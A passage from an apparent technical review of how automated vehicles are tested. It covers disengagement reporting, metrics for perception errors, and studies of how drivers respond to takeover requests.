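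The team also found that disengagements were more common at low speed. This is partly a matter of definition, since a deadlocked van is stationary. The finding doesn't mean that the perception software works better at 80 km/h.

### California's disengagement reports

California's reports covered far more driving but with much less analysis. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements from 144 vehicles across 1.1 million miles of driving between September 2014 and November 2016.

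Companies chose their own report formats, and many reports were scanned documents. The researchers converted them to text and built a dictionary of phrases associated with each cause, which they checked by hand. A program then assigned each report to the cause whose phrases it matched most. For example, a report that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle" was classified under perception, and one that mentioned a "watchdog error" under the computer system. The researchers concluded that machine-learning systems caused 64 per cent of disengagements, with perception accounting for about 44 per cent of the total and planning and control for 20 per cent.

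The abstract applies the 64 per cent to all disengagements, but the figure describes only about a quarter of the data. The paper breaks down causes for five companies, and the researchers set Tesla aside because 98 per cent of its causes were unknown. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) filed 1,431 reports, of which about 921, or 64 per cent, fall under machine learning. The breakdown omits Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which filed 3,427 reports, nearly two thirds of the total.

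The categories also bias the results towards machine learning as an explanation. Banerjee and colleagues counted undetected roadworks, emergency vehicles, rain and sun glare as perception problems. They also counted Waymo's entries about a "recklessly behaving road user", although the software may have detected that person correctly. By contrast, 83 per cent of Volkswagen's disengagements were attributed to computer hardware or software and 3 per cent to machine learning. The system itself initiated all of Volkswagen's reported disengagements, so they would not include cases where a driver reacted to an object the software had missed.

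Seegert and colleagues cite later studies that used machine learning to group reports or predict their causes, and a 2025 study by Ansarinejad, Gaweesh and Ahmed that used large language models to extract information from the written descriptions. A language model can group "failed to detect", "did not see" and "late recognition" as similar problems, which a list of phrases may miss. But it can't recover what the company left out. If the entry mentions only a reckless road user, labelling perception as the cause would be a guess. A fair test would compare the model's labels with those of engineers who had the vehicle's full logs.

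### Why miles per disengagement can't rank companies

Ranking companies by miles per disengagement can hide large differences in their accident rates. In the 2018 study's data, GM Cruise drove 10,015 miles with 284 disengagements and Delphi drove 19,751 miles with 572, so both averaged about 35 miles per disengagement. But Cruise reported 14 accidents, while Delphi reported one over almost twice the distance. Most accidents in the data were minor, and in some, another driver hit the test car from behind.

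We can't tell from the reports why two companies' disengagement rates differ. One company may have driven on busier streets, or its drivers may have intervened later. If two companies have identical software and one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, that company will report more disengagements and probably have fewer crashes. Ranking the two by miles per disengagement would put the more cautious company second and give it a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer.

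Companies also counted different things. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the old rule covered takeovers that followed a technology failure or were needed for safe operation, and each company interpreted "failure" and "safe" for itself. Bosch and GM Cruise labelled all their disengagements as planned tests. Seegert and colleagues cite rates from studies of the California reports that range from one disengagement in 5,000 miles to three per mile. This 15,000-fold difference is hard to attribute to software quality alone.

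The reports also omitted some of the most important driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the final annual release under the old system, covers the year to November 2025 and excludes vehicles operating under deployment permits, which allow public service after testing. A company that moves its best-performing cars from testing to public service may therefore report a worse disengagement rate even though its software hasn't changed. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

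A company can still learn from the trend in its own disengagement rate if it keeps the routes, driver instructions and definitions the same. Banerjee and colleagues found that disengagements per mile generally fell as companies accumulated miles. Part of that pattern reflects differences between companies, because Waymo had both the most miles and the lowest rate.

### What replaced the reports

California at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. A 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed that change, and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2024), welcomed the draft's revised definition and additional reporting. SFCTA (2025) asked for disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles. It argued that regulators can't assess safety if companies report disengagements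 during testing but not after deployment.

Companies opposed the expansion. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, they saw no link between disengagements and safety and preferred direct measures, such as collision rates compared with those of human drivers. They also argued that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures are essentially the same event, in which a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The DMV accepted the case for dropping disengagement reports in December 2025, after SFCTA sent its comments. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the new rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect over the following months.

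The Munich bus case doesn't fit the claim that the three kinds of event are the same, because the van was accelerating towards the bus when the person took over and so was nowhere near a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules makes a better argument, that the old reports mixed safety-critical failures with precautionary and routine interventions. The Munich results support this, since a fifth of the interventions there were unnecessary. Tighter definitions could also have addressed this problem. California DMV's earlier *Final Statement of Reasons* for driverless testing records a commenter's request that the department help companies report disengagements more specifically and consistently.

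Three new measures cover much of the same ground.

| Measure | What companies report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures that affect the driving task | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Precautionary takeovers, and perhaps errors by a detector with no technical fault |
| Immobilisations | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue | Deadlocks that a safety driver resolves |
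| Hard braking in automated mode | The vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Events on slower city streets, and objects the software never recognises |

Under the first measure, the Munich van's three hardware failures and its localisation failure would probably count, and the six unnecessary interventions would not. The eight lost objects are harder to classify. A detector that loses a bus may have no broken part and may be running its trained model correctly, so a company could argue that there was no malfunction. The DMV's list of causes includes weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests a broader reading. But the company classifies each takeover first, and the DMV does not learn of those classified as precautionary unless it asks.

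In its comments on the revised draft, the agency identified a similar problem with immobilisations (SFMTA, 2025). A company might decide that a car waiting for remote help is still able to continue, even if it blocks the street for half an hour. The agency also objected to the phrase "active travel lane", because companies could decide which lanes are active. It asked for mileage by county and large city, which is needed to calculate separate rates for dense and quiet streets.

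Hard braking is easier to define, but it can be a sign of either good or bad driving. As SFMTA points out, a car may brake hard because a child has run out from behind a van, or because it approached a visible hazard too fast. Companies argued that reporting too many harmless events would mislead the public, and the DMV limited the measure to roads with higher speed limits. SFMTA asked the DMV to reconsider, since most of California's automated driving has taken place in San Francisco, which has hardly any such roads.

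The braking reports contain some evidence about perception. Companies must give the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. A short distance and a high closing speed may indicate a late detection, which investigators can look for in the vehicle's logs.

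## Measuring perception errors on the road

To confirm that a car detected an object late, testers must compare the car's object list with an independent record of where the object was. This comparison also reveals errors that caused neither braking nor a takeover.

### Types of error

| Error | Example | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A pedestrian in a dark coat never appears in the object list | Share of encounters without a usable detection |
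| False object | The list contains a car where there is only steam from a drain | False objects in the car's path per 100 km, and how long each lasts |
| Wrong class | The software labels a person pushing a bicycle "cyclist" | How often it confuses each pair of classes |
| Lost track | A bus vanishes from the list while in plain view, as happened in Munich | Number and length of the gaps |
| Wrong position or speed | A cyclist riding at 20 km/h appears in the list at 8 km/h | Error in metres or km/h, with its direction |
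| Late detection | A motorcycle in view from 120 metres enters the list at 40 | Distance and time at the first confirmed detection |

The error types overlap, so testers may classify the same event differently. If a cyclist disappears from the list for two seconds and returns with a new identity number, one tester may count a lost track and another a missed object. Written rules should settle such cases before counting starts. Testers should also keep the direction of each position error, because opposite errors cancel out when averaged. A lorry listed two metres too near makes the car brake early, while one listed two metres too far leaves the car two metres less to stop in.

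In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in 32 public road-test videos, which show about ten hours of driving by nine makes of system. They compared the street in each video with the display inside the car and found 71 scenes with errors in perception, prediction, planning or another function. They judged that 62 of these could have ended in a collision or another hazard if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. The videos are not a random sample, and a display may omit objects that the software has detected, so these counts can't be used to estimate an error rate. The study's notes on timing are more useful, because the length of an error largely determines whether it matters. Missed objects, false objects and wrong positions could each be sporadic or last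 for several seconds.

### Making ground truth

Most ground truth starts with human labels. An annotator views the lidar points from above alongside the camera images, draws a box around each road user, chooses a class and follows the object through the recording. nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has two labelled frames per second. At 50 km/h a car covers seven metres between labelled frames, so anyone measuring the distance at first detection has to interpolate the boxes or label more frames.

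Hand labelling is too slow for thousands of hours of driving, so developers also label with offline models, which run after the drive and see later frames as well as earlier ones. If a pedestrian 80 metres away returns only three lidar points, the onboard detector has to classify them immediately. An offline model can find her when she is 15 metres away and easy to recognise, then track her backwards in time to those three points. This works well for identifying late detections, but it fails for someone who turns into a doorway at 60 metres and never comes close. And if developers trained both models on the same labels, both may overlook a person in a wheelchair for the same reason.

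A cheaper method compares the car's sensors with each other. If the camera and radar both detect another vehicle and the lidar does not, the disagreement is counted as a lidar miss by majority vote. This requires no annotator, so a developer can run it across a whole fleet.

Voting works only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors independently misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. All three then miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If heavy spray also blinds all three in one encounter per thousand, shared misses become about a thousand times more common. The vote records none of these misses, because the sensors agree. When only two sensors miss a pedestrian, the vote counts the third sensor's correct detection as a false object.

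Human labels and offline models both rely on the car's own recordings, so neither can identify a person who left no trace in the images or lidar data. Comparing two labelling methods provides a partial check. For example, if one method finds 9,900 pedestrians and the other finds 9,800, with 9,750 in common, then the first alone found 150 and the second alone found 50. If the methods err independently, the number missed by both is about 150 × 50 / 9,750, which is less than one. The real number could be far higher, because a dark figure on an unlit road is hard for both methods to detect.

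References outside the car catch more of these shared errors. Testers can fit a second vehicle with satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres, or film a junction from a mast or a drone. But the positioning unit locates only the vehicle that carries it, and drones don't fly in the storms that testers most want to examine. A reasonable compromise is to use outside references for a small part of the driving, in conditions likely to affect several sensors at once, and to estimate from that part how many objects the cheaper method misses. Testers need this estimate because they can't establish a miss rate of 0.1 per cent with a reference that overlooks 0.5 per cent of pedestrians.

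### Precision, recall and runs of misses

To score a detector, testers first pair each detection with a real object nearby. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) accept a pair if the two centres are at most two metres apart. A car detected 2.1 metres from its true position therefore counts as both a missed object and a false detection, although a planner might easily cope with the error.

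Precision is the share of listed objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the software listed:

precision = true detections / (true detections + false objects)

recall = true detections / (true detections + missed objects)

If a recording contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians, counted frame by frame, and the detector lists 9,500 of them plus 500 that don't exist, recall and precision are both 95 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold for listing an object usually raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers often summarise this trade-off as mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over the range of recall and then over object classes.

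All three figures give the same weight to a parked car 50 metres away in another lane and a car stopped 10 metres ahead. They also do not depend on the order in which errors occur. Suppose a detector that runs ten times a second misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in ten given consecutive frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector lists her in all ten frames or in none, the chance is 1 per cent. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the second that those ten frames cover.

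Real detectors fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the chance of a miss in one frame, given a miss in the frame before. The chance of missing ten frames in a row is then 0.01 × *r*⁹, which is about 1 in 50,000 for *r* = 0.5 and about 1 in 260 for *r* = 0.9. High values of *r* are plausible because successive images are nearly identical. If low sun or a dark hedge hides the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably still hide her a tenth of a second later.

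Kaul and colleagues describe a recording in which a detector that combines lidar and camera data had no match for a car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The recording is from Argoverse 2, a public dataset labelled ten times a second, so the gap lasted some 160 frames. The detector's recall for cars on that dataset was 0.56, so if misses were independent, the chance of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. The detector may have placed the car more than two metres from its true position rather than missed it entirely, but in either case the errors were clearly not independent.

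### Counting failures per encounter

Counting encounters requires no assumptions about successive frames. Suppose two detectors each process 1,000 encounters of 100 frames. One misses a single frame in every encounter, while the other misses all 100 frames in ten encounters and none elsewhere. Both have a recall of 99 per cent, but only the second detector's ten missed encounters are likely to matter.

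To count perception failures, testers need a definition of failure, which they can derive from the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h that is about 23 metres on a dry road. With a margin of seven metres, testers might record a failure if the object list has no confirmed entry for a pedestrian in the car's path by the time she is 30 metres away. They would also record one if her entry later disappears for longer than the tracker can bridge by projecting her last known movement. An object that flickers in the list at 80 metres would not count as a failure at this speed, but the same flicker might matter at 70 km/h, so the limit has to vary with speed and road surface.

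Testers should count each failure once, however many frames it lasts, and group people hidden by the same circumstance. If glare hides 20 pedestrians on one crossing, treating them as 20 independent encounters would overstate the trial's evidence. Publishing the number of detection gaps longer than 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds also helps readers apply a different limit for another planner or speed.

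### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Encounter counts still need a way to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. The simplest uses the time to collision, which is the distance *R* to an object divided by the closing speed Δ*v*. It shows how urgent a situation is, but not how hard the car must brake. Kaul and colleagues therefore calculate the deceleration the car would need. If the object keeps a constant speed, this is

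*a* = Δ*v*² / [2(*R* − Δ*v* × *t*)],

where *t* is the delay before the brakes act, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car closing at 5 m/s on an object 15 metres ahead and a car closing at 25 m/s on one 75 metres ahead both have three seconds to collision. The slower car needs to brake at only 0.9 m/s², the faster one at 4.6 m/s².

For each missed object, the researchers take the highest value of *a* during the miss. For each false object, they multiply the average braking it would require by its duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In one nuScenes recording, a false object stayed in the list for 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

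They applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and found that 65 to 93 per cent of errors were below their thresholds for a critical error. The nuScenes results for cars also show why one accuracy figure isn't enough to decide which system is better.

| System | Recall | Missed cars | Critical misses | False cars | Critical false cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
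| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 0.70 | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 0.60 | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

BEVFusion missed more cars, including more in situations that would require hard braking, but produced about a tenth as many false detections. The table counts whole tracks rather than frames, so a car missed for five seconds counts once.

Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their count of critical misses is much too high. Their program uses only speed and acceleration, not a map, to determine whether a collision is possible, so it includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road. About 90 per cent of the critical misses for cars on nuScenes were outside the recording vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The researchers recommend using the scores to find recordings worth a closer look, but advise against using them to certify safety.

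The scores can also be too low. In the Argoverse case, the highest braking demand during the 16-second miss was a moderate 2.4 m/s², partly because both vehicles were slowing down. The recording car presumably slowed because its driver had noticed the car ahead. An automated car that relied on the failed detector might have kept its speed and needed to brake much harder.

#### Boxes that are too far away

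Position errors need their own measure because the standard one, intersection over union (IoU), does not depend on the direction of the error. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For example, suppose a lorry is eight metres long and its rear is 20 metres ahead. A predicted box of the right size that is two metres too near or too far overlaps the true box by six metres. Together the boxes span ten metres, so the IoU is 0.6 in both cases.

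*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives more weight to the near side of the object. It weights each point of the true box by (*D*/*d*)^α, where *D* is the distance to the centre of the box, *d* is the distance to the point, and α sets how strongly nearness counts. With α = 2, the lorry's box scores about 0.65 if it is too near and 0.55 if it is too far.

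The choice of measure can change a conclusion about sensors. At a junction in Garching, near Munich, Liao and colleagues compared a car's own lidar with the same lidar plus one at the roadside. Under ordinary IoU, the roadside sensor raised the car's detection score from 57.0 to 67.5 per cent. Under the weighted version, it raised the score only from 55.1 to 55.8 per cent, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

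The same team had earlier developed a related score, which checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the real one. In simulated driving, this score combined with the standard nuScenes score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP. This is good evidence that the combined score ranks detectors better than mAP does, at least with that simulator's planner and traffic. The combined score doesn't show how many collisions a particular error would cause on a road.

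Errors in different parts of perception can also interact. If the software misplaces a lane line, a correctly located car may appear to be in the next lane. *EPSM* (2025) therefore combines object and lane detection in one safety score. On the DeepAccident dataset, the score identified critical errors that precision and recall did not.

#### Asking what a planner would do

Another approach feeds the object list to a planner and measures how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and a list of objects, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square over the next few seconds. They run it once with the true objects, which gives probabilities *P*, and once with the detected objects, which gives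 *Q*. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is

PKL = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*),

summed over all squares and future moments. A perfect object list gives zero.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, stopping before a crossing and driving on. With a pedestrian in the list, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1. If the detector misses her and the probabilities swap, the PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If it misses a parked car instead and the probabilities change only to 0.85 and 0.15, the PKL is about 0.01.

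Philion and colleagues then showed crowd workers pairs of flawed object lists for the same scene, choosing pairs that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked in opposite order of danger. Workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses across 75 scenes. This supports the claim that PKL matches common sense, though some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task, and none of the answers involved an actual crash.

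Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, scored all entries in a nuScenes detection contest and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between PKL and mAP. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation fell to 0.47, so a developer choosing between two strong detectors could pick a different one depending on the measure.

PKL can give the same score to very different errors. In the example above, a false pedestrian that makes the planner stop needlessly on an empty road would also score 1.76, the same as running someone over. PKL also depends on how difficult the scene is for the planner, so it can improve even when detection gets worse. Guo and colleagues found that a camera-based detector's mAP fell from 0.30 overall to 0.08 at night, while its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. They suggest that emptier roads made planning easier.

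The planner may also be wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that PKL's planner receives no route, so it may lack information about whether the car is meant to turn left or right. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a rival planner-based metric and reports that it caught serious errors that PKL missed. In one of its examples, errors in the object list turned gentle braking into a sudden jolt. Using the car's own planner makes the score more relevant to that car, but developers then have to recalculate old results whenever the planner changes. It makes sense to report a planner-based score next to the count of failures per encounter, broken down by light and weather.

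### From a vehicle target to a component target

None of these scores says how good a detector has to be. That depends on how much harm the vehicle as a whole may cause, and the link between the two is

*H* = λ × *p* × *q*.

Here *H* is the rate of harm per kilometre, λ is the number of relevant encounters per kilometre, *p* is the chance that a miss lasts too long in one encounter, and *q* is the chance that nothing else then prevents the harm.

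Suppose a developer allows the whole vehicle one injury crash per 10 million km and reserves a tenth of that for pedestrians it detects too late. *H* is then 10⁻⁸ per km. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 50 km, λ is 0.02. Suppose also that in nine cases out of ten a separate emergency brake works or the pedestrian gets out of the way, so that *q* is 0.1. The detector's target is

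*p* = 10⁻⁸ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or one failure in 200,000 encounters. The car would have to drive 10 million km to meet that many pedestrians.

Trial records can supply λ if testers logged encounters as well as distance. *q* is harder to obtain and easy to get wrong, because it has to be the probability that the emergency brake fails when the main detector has already failed. If spray blinds both systems, the brake's good record in dry weather is irrelevant. If *q* is 0.5 rather than 0.1, the target tightens to one failure in a million encounters.

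Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose nine tenths of the encounters happen by day, with *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *q* = 0.1, and the rest at night, with *p* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ and *q* = 0.3. The average *p* is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the target. But if the developer calculates the harm for day and night separately and adds the results, *H* is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, more than two and a half times the allowance, and almost all of it comes from the night encounters. The calculation should therefore use a separate row for each important condition.

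Developers also need a target for the rate of false objects. If false objects cause one hard braking per 10,000 km, and one in 1,000 of these leads to an injury because the car behind runs into the vehicle, the result is 10⁻⁷ injury crashes per km, which is the vehicle's entire allowance. A developer who lowers the detection threshold to catch more pedestrians has to check this crash rate as well.

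Liao and colleagues estimate collisions directly from detection scores. They assume that collisions at a junction fall linearly as the detection score rises, and estimate that roadside sensors would cut them from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, including a correlation of −0.8 that they did not measure at the junction. Under the same linear relationship, a junction with 1.44 collisions a year would have none once the roadside sensors were in place. An encounter-based calculation also depends on uncertain inputs, but a reviewer can challenge each one separately.

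### Confidence estimates and unfamiliar inputs

Detectors usually attach a confidence to each object, and the software discards objects below a threshold. The threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. Guo and colleagues varied one lidar detector's threshold for cars and found a PKL of 2.02 at 0.1, 0.64 at 0.5 and 3.60 at 0.9. False objects disturbed the plan at the low threshold, and missed objects disturbed it at the high one. A trial report therefore needs to give the threshold the car used.

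Confidence is useful to the planner only if it is calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of detections with a confidence of 0.9 are real objects. To check this, testers group detections by confidence and compare each group with ground truth. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of real objects, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 9,000 detections have a confidence of 0.99 and 8,950 of them are real, while 1,000 have a confidence of 0.9 and only 800 are real. The gaps are 0.004 and 0.10, and the weighted average is 0.014. The average is small even though one in five detections in the second group is false. If most of that group comes from wet nights, the confidence values the planner receives on wet nights will be too high.

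Calibration also covers only the objects the detector lists. A pedestrian the detector missed has no confidence value, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss many people.

Some developers add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. It may compare the network's internal values with those from training images, or run several networks and look for disagreement. It should catch conditions such as smoke, floods and closed lanes, which have all led to recalls. To test a monitor, developers can leave one condition, such as snow, out of the training data and check how often the monitor flags it.

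False alarms are a serious problem when the conditions the monitor is meant to detect are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of such scenes but also 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the car slowed down for every alarm, more than 99 per cent of those slowdowns would be unnecessary.

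A monitor can also miss errors on ordinary inputs, because a network may be wrong about a familiar street. Testers should therefore count the errors that remain after flagging. Suppose 300 of 10,000 detections are wrong, and the monitor flags 240 of these along with 960 correct ones. That leaves 60 wrong detections unflagged, or 0.6 per cent of the total, and 8,740 correct ones that the car can use normally. The 60 unflagged errors matter most for safety, and testers should check whether they occur in the same encounters.

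Disagreement between separately developed systems can be another sign of a perception error. In one simulated scene that Fu and colleagues describe, Baidu's Apollo software detected a cyclist only after he had crossed the car's path, while Autoware detected him earlier. However, two systems that agree may share the same error, as with voting between sensors.

### Testing end-to-end models

If an end-to-end model doesn't output an object list, testers can still label the real objects and compare them with the path the model plans. For each path, they calculate whether the car would hit a labelled object and how hard it would have to brake to avoid one. Testers can use these results to identify bad responses, but not to explain what caused them.

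Many recent models also detect objects as an intermediate step in planning a path, which allows a more direct test. Liao and colleagues experimented with SparseDrive, a network that learns detection, prediction and planning together. They changed only the training penalty for detection errors, to give more weight to covering the near side of each object. They ran each version ten times on nuScenes and averaged the results.

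| Version | Standard detection score | Planned paths that collide | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| Near side weighted, α = 2 | 51.7% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| Near side weighted, α = 4 | 51.5% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

Collisions fell by 30 per cent with the stronger weighting, although the standard detection score became slightly worse. A developer who selected versions by that score alone would have kept the one with the most collisions. The experiment also suggests that detection quality affects the planned path in this design.

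The reduction is less certain than the percentage makes it look. If each rate is a share of roughly 6,000 labelled moments, about the size of the nuScenes validation set, collisions fell from about seven per run to about five. Ten training runs reduce the effect of chance in training, but they all use the same scenes. As is usual with a replay, the test also cannot show how a model would cope after drifting a little further off course every second.

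If a model doesn't output detections, testers can alter the recording and see whether the planned path changes. Philion and colleagues did something similar with their planner by removing one labelled object at a time. The objects whose removal changed the plan most were not always the nearest to the car.

To test whether an object affects the path an end-to-end model plans, testers have to remove it from the camera images and lidar data, including earlier frames if the network uses them. Suppose they choose 200 recordings in which a pedestrian crosses and nothing else gives the car a reason to brake. They run the exact network from the trial on each recording, with and without the pedestrian, and compare the speeds it plans for two seconds later. If removing the pedestrian raises the planned speed substantially in 190 recordings but hardly at all in the other ten, those ten deserve investigation,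 because the pedestrian may not have affected the planned path.

The testers also need a control, because editing leaves traces such as blurred patches or missing lidar points. They can erase an equal area of empty pavement from each recording. If this changes the planned speed as much as removing the pedestrian does, the model is probably reacting to the editing, and the 190 apparent successes are not reliable evidence either.

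## Testing how drivers respond to a takeover request

A driver who receives a takeover request from a Level 3 system may have spent the past half hour reading. A trial therefore has to measure how the driver responds as well as how the software performs, and continue measuring after the automation switches off.

### The steps of a takeover

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the signal, look at the road, get their hands and feet into position, deactivate the automation, understand the traffic and control the car. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, timed several of these steps on a Swedish test track. The 33 drivers in their study received a request after 30 minutes in a car that appeared to drive itself.

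| Step | What testers record | Average time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | First visible reaction, such as a glance at the display | 0.8 s |
| Look at the road | First forward glance, then the share of gaze on the road | 2.9 to 3.4 s for the first glance |
| Position hands and feet | Video of the steering wheel and pedals | 2.7 s for the hands |
| Deactivate the automation | A signal in the car's log | 4.4 to 5.0 s |
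| Understand the scene | Mirror checks, spoken comments, answers to questions afterwards | No single time |
| Control the car | Speed, lane position, steering and braking, compared with manual driving | From deactivation onwards |

The order of actions after a takeover request varies between drivers. Most looked at the display first, then some reached for the wheel and others put down what they were holding. Annotators time most of these actions by marking in the video when, for example, a hand touches the wheel.

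Understanding is the hardest step to measure, because a driver can look at a van without realising it is stationary. Pipkorn and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had seen the obstacle before the car ahead moved out of the way, and whether they had realised they needed to act. These answers are useful, but people may misremember what they knew a few seconds before a near miss.

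### Why takeover time is a poor measure on its own

Suppose one driver deactivates the automation three seconds after a takeover request but doesn't look at the road until six seconds have passed. Another looks up after two seconds, watches the traffic and deactivates the automation after six. The first driver has the shorter takeover time, but at 80 km/h she is responsible for the car for 67 metres before she looks at the road.

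Takeover time also depends on how the driver switches the automation off. In the Swedish experiments, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. In most simulator studies, braking or steering to avoid an obstacle also deactivates the system, so the takeover time includes the time the driver takes to decide what to do.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 takeover studies. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) gives its average takeover time as 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 60 metres. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect, according to the summary of the same analysis in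 *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026).

The average is hard to use as a design target because takeover time depends on urgency. In another 2019 review, McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second available before a collision adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. A driver with ten seconds available would take about 0.8 seconds longer than one with seven, perhaps only because there was less need to hurry. A carmaker also can't work out from an average of study averages how long the slowest driver in a hundred will take.

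### The Gothenburg road study

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) recorded where drivers looked during drives on a public ring road in Gothenburg. The 30 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but none was a test driver or had helped to develop automated driving. A human driver secretly simulated the automation, using a second steering wheel and pedals in the back of a Volvo XC90. Participants could see this person's head and shoulders, so the researchers told them the person was there to supervise the system for safety.

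Each participant drove two laps of about 30 km, with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself on four stretches of four to six minutes, during which participants could use a phone, magazine or tablet. Each stretch ended with a takeover request. A tone sounded, the words "Autopilot ending" appeared on the instrument cluster behind the wheel, and a red bar counted down six seconds.

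The researchers coded each driver's gaze ten times a second, from 30 seconds before the request to 30 seconds after it. They had usable video for 112 of the 120 requests.

| Moment or period | Gaze on the road ahead | Distance since the request at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, for comparison | 71 to 75% | – |
| Automated driving, last 30 s before the request | 41% | – |
| At the request | 37% | 0 m |
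| 1 s after | 8% | 22 m |
| First 6 s | 34% | 0 to 133 m |
| 15 to 30 s after | 71% | 333 to 667 m |

Many drivers who had been looking ahead looked down to read the takeover request. In three quarters of cases, drivers looked at the instrument cluster at least twice during the countdown. A study that recorded only the first forward glance would have missed the later glances away from the road.

A second paper on the same experiment, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), covers the physical response. Every driver deactivated the automation within ten seconds, or 222 metres at 80 km/h. The countdown lasted only six seconds, so this result doesn't show that six seconds is enough for everyone. In 72 per cent of cases, drivers looked first at the instrument cluster. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted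 and automated driving* (2022), adds that 5 per cent deactivated the automation without having looked forward.

This is strong evidence that a driver can have control of the car without yet watching the road properly. The 15-second figure is less exact. The researchers chose it by looking at a graph of the gaze data, and in places they give the recovery time as 15 to 30 seconds. They also counted mirror checks as looking away from the road, although a driver about to take over needs to know what is behind the car.

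Another weakness of the comparison with manual driving is that participants were alone for the manual drive but had a test leader and the hidden driver with them for the automated one. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden driver's presence may have made people feel safer and so encouraged long glances away. The longest glance lasted about five minutes in the automated drive, compared with 3.6 seconds in the manual one.

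Practice within the hour made little difference to how drivers responded. At each of the four requests, they looked at the road for 35 to 37 per cent of the countdown. Before the first request, they watched the road 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 34 per cent before the later ones. This difference was not statistically significant, partly because drivers varied so much, but it would be consistent with drivers starting to relax once they had seen the system work.

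### Early requests and longer automation

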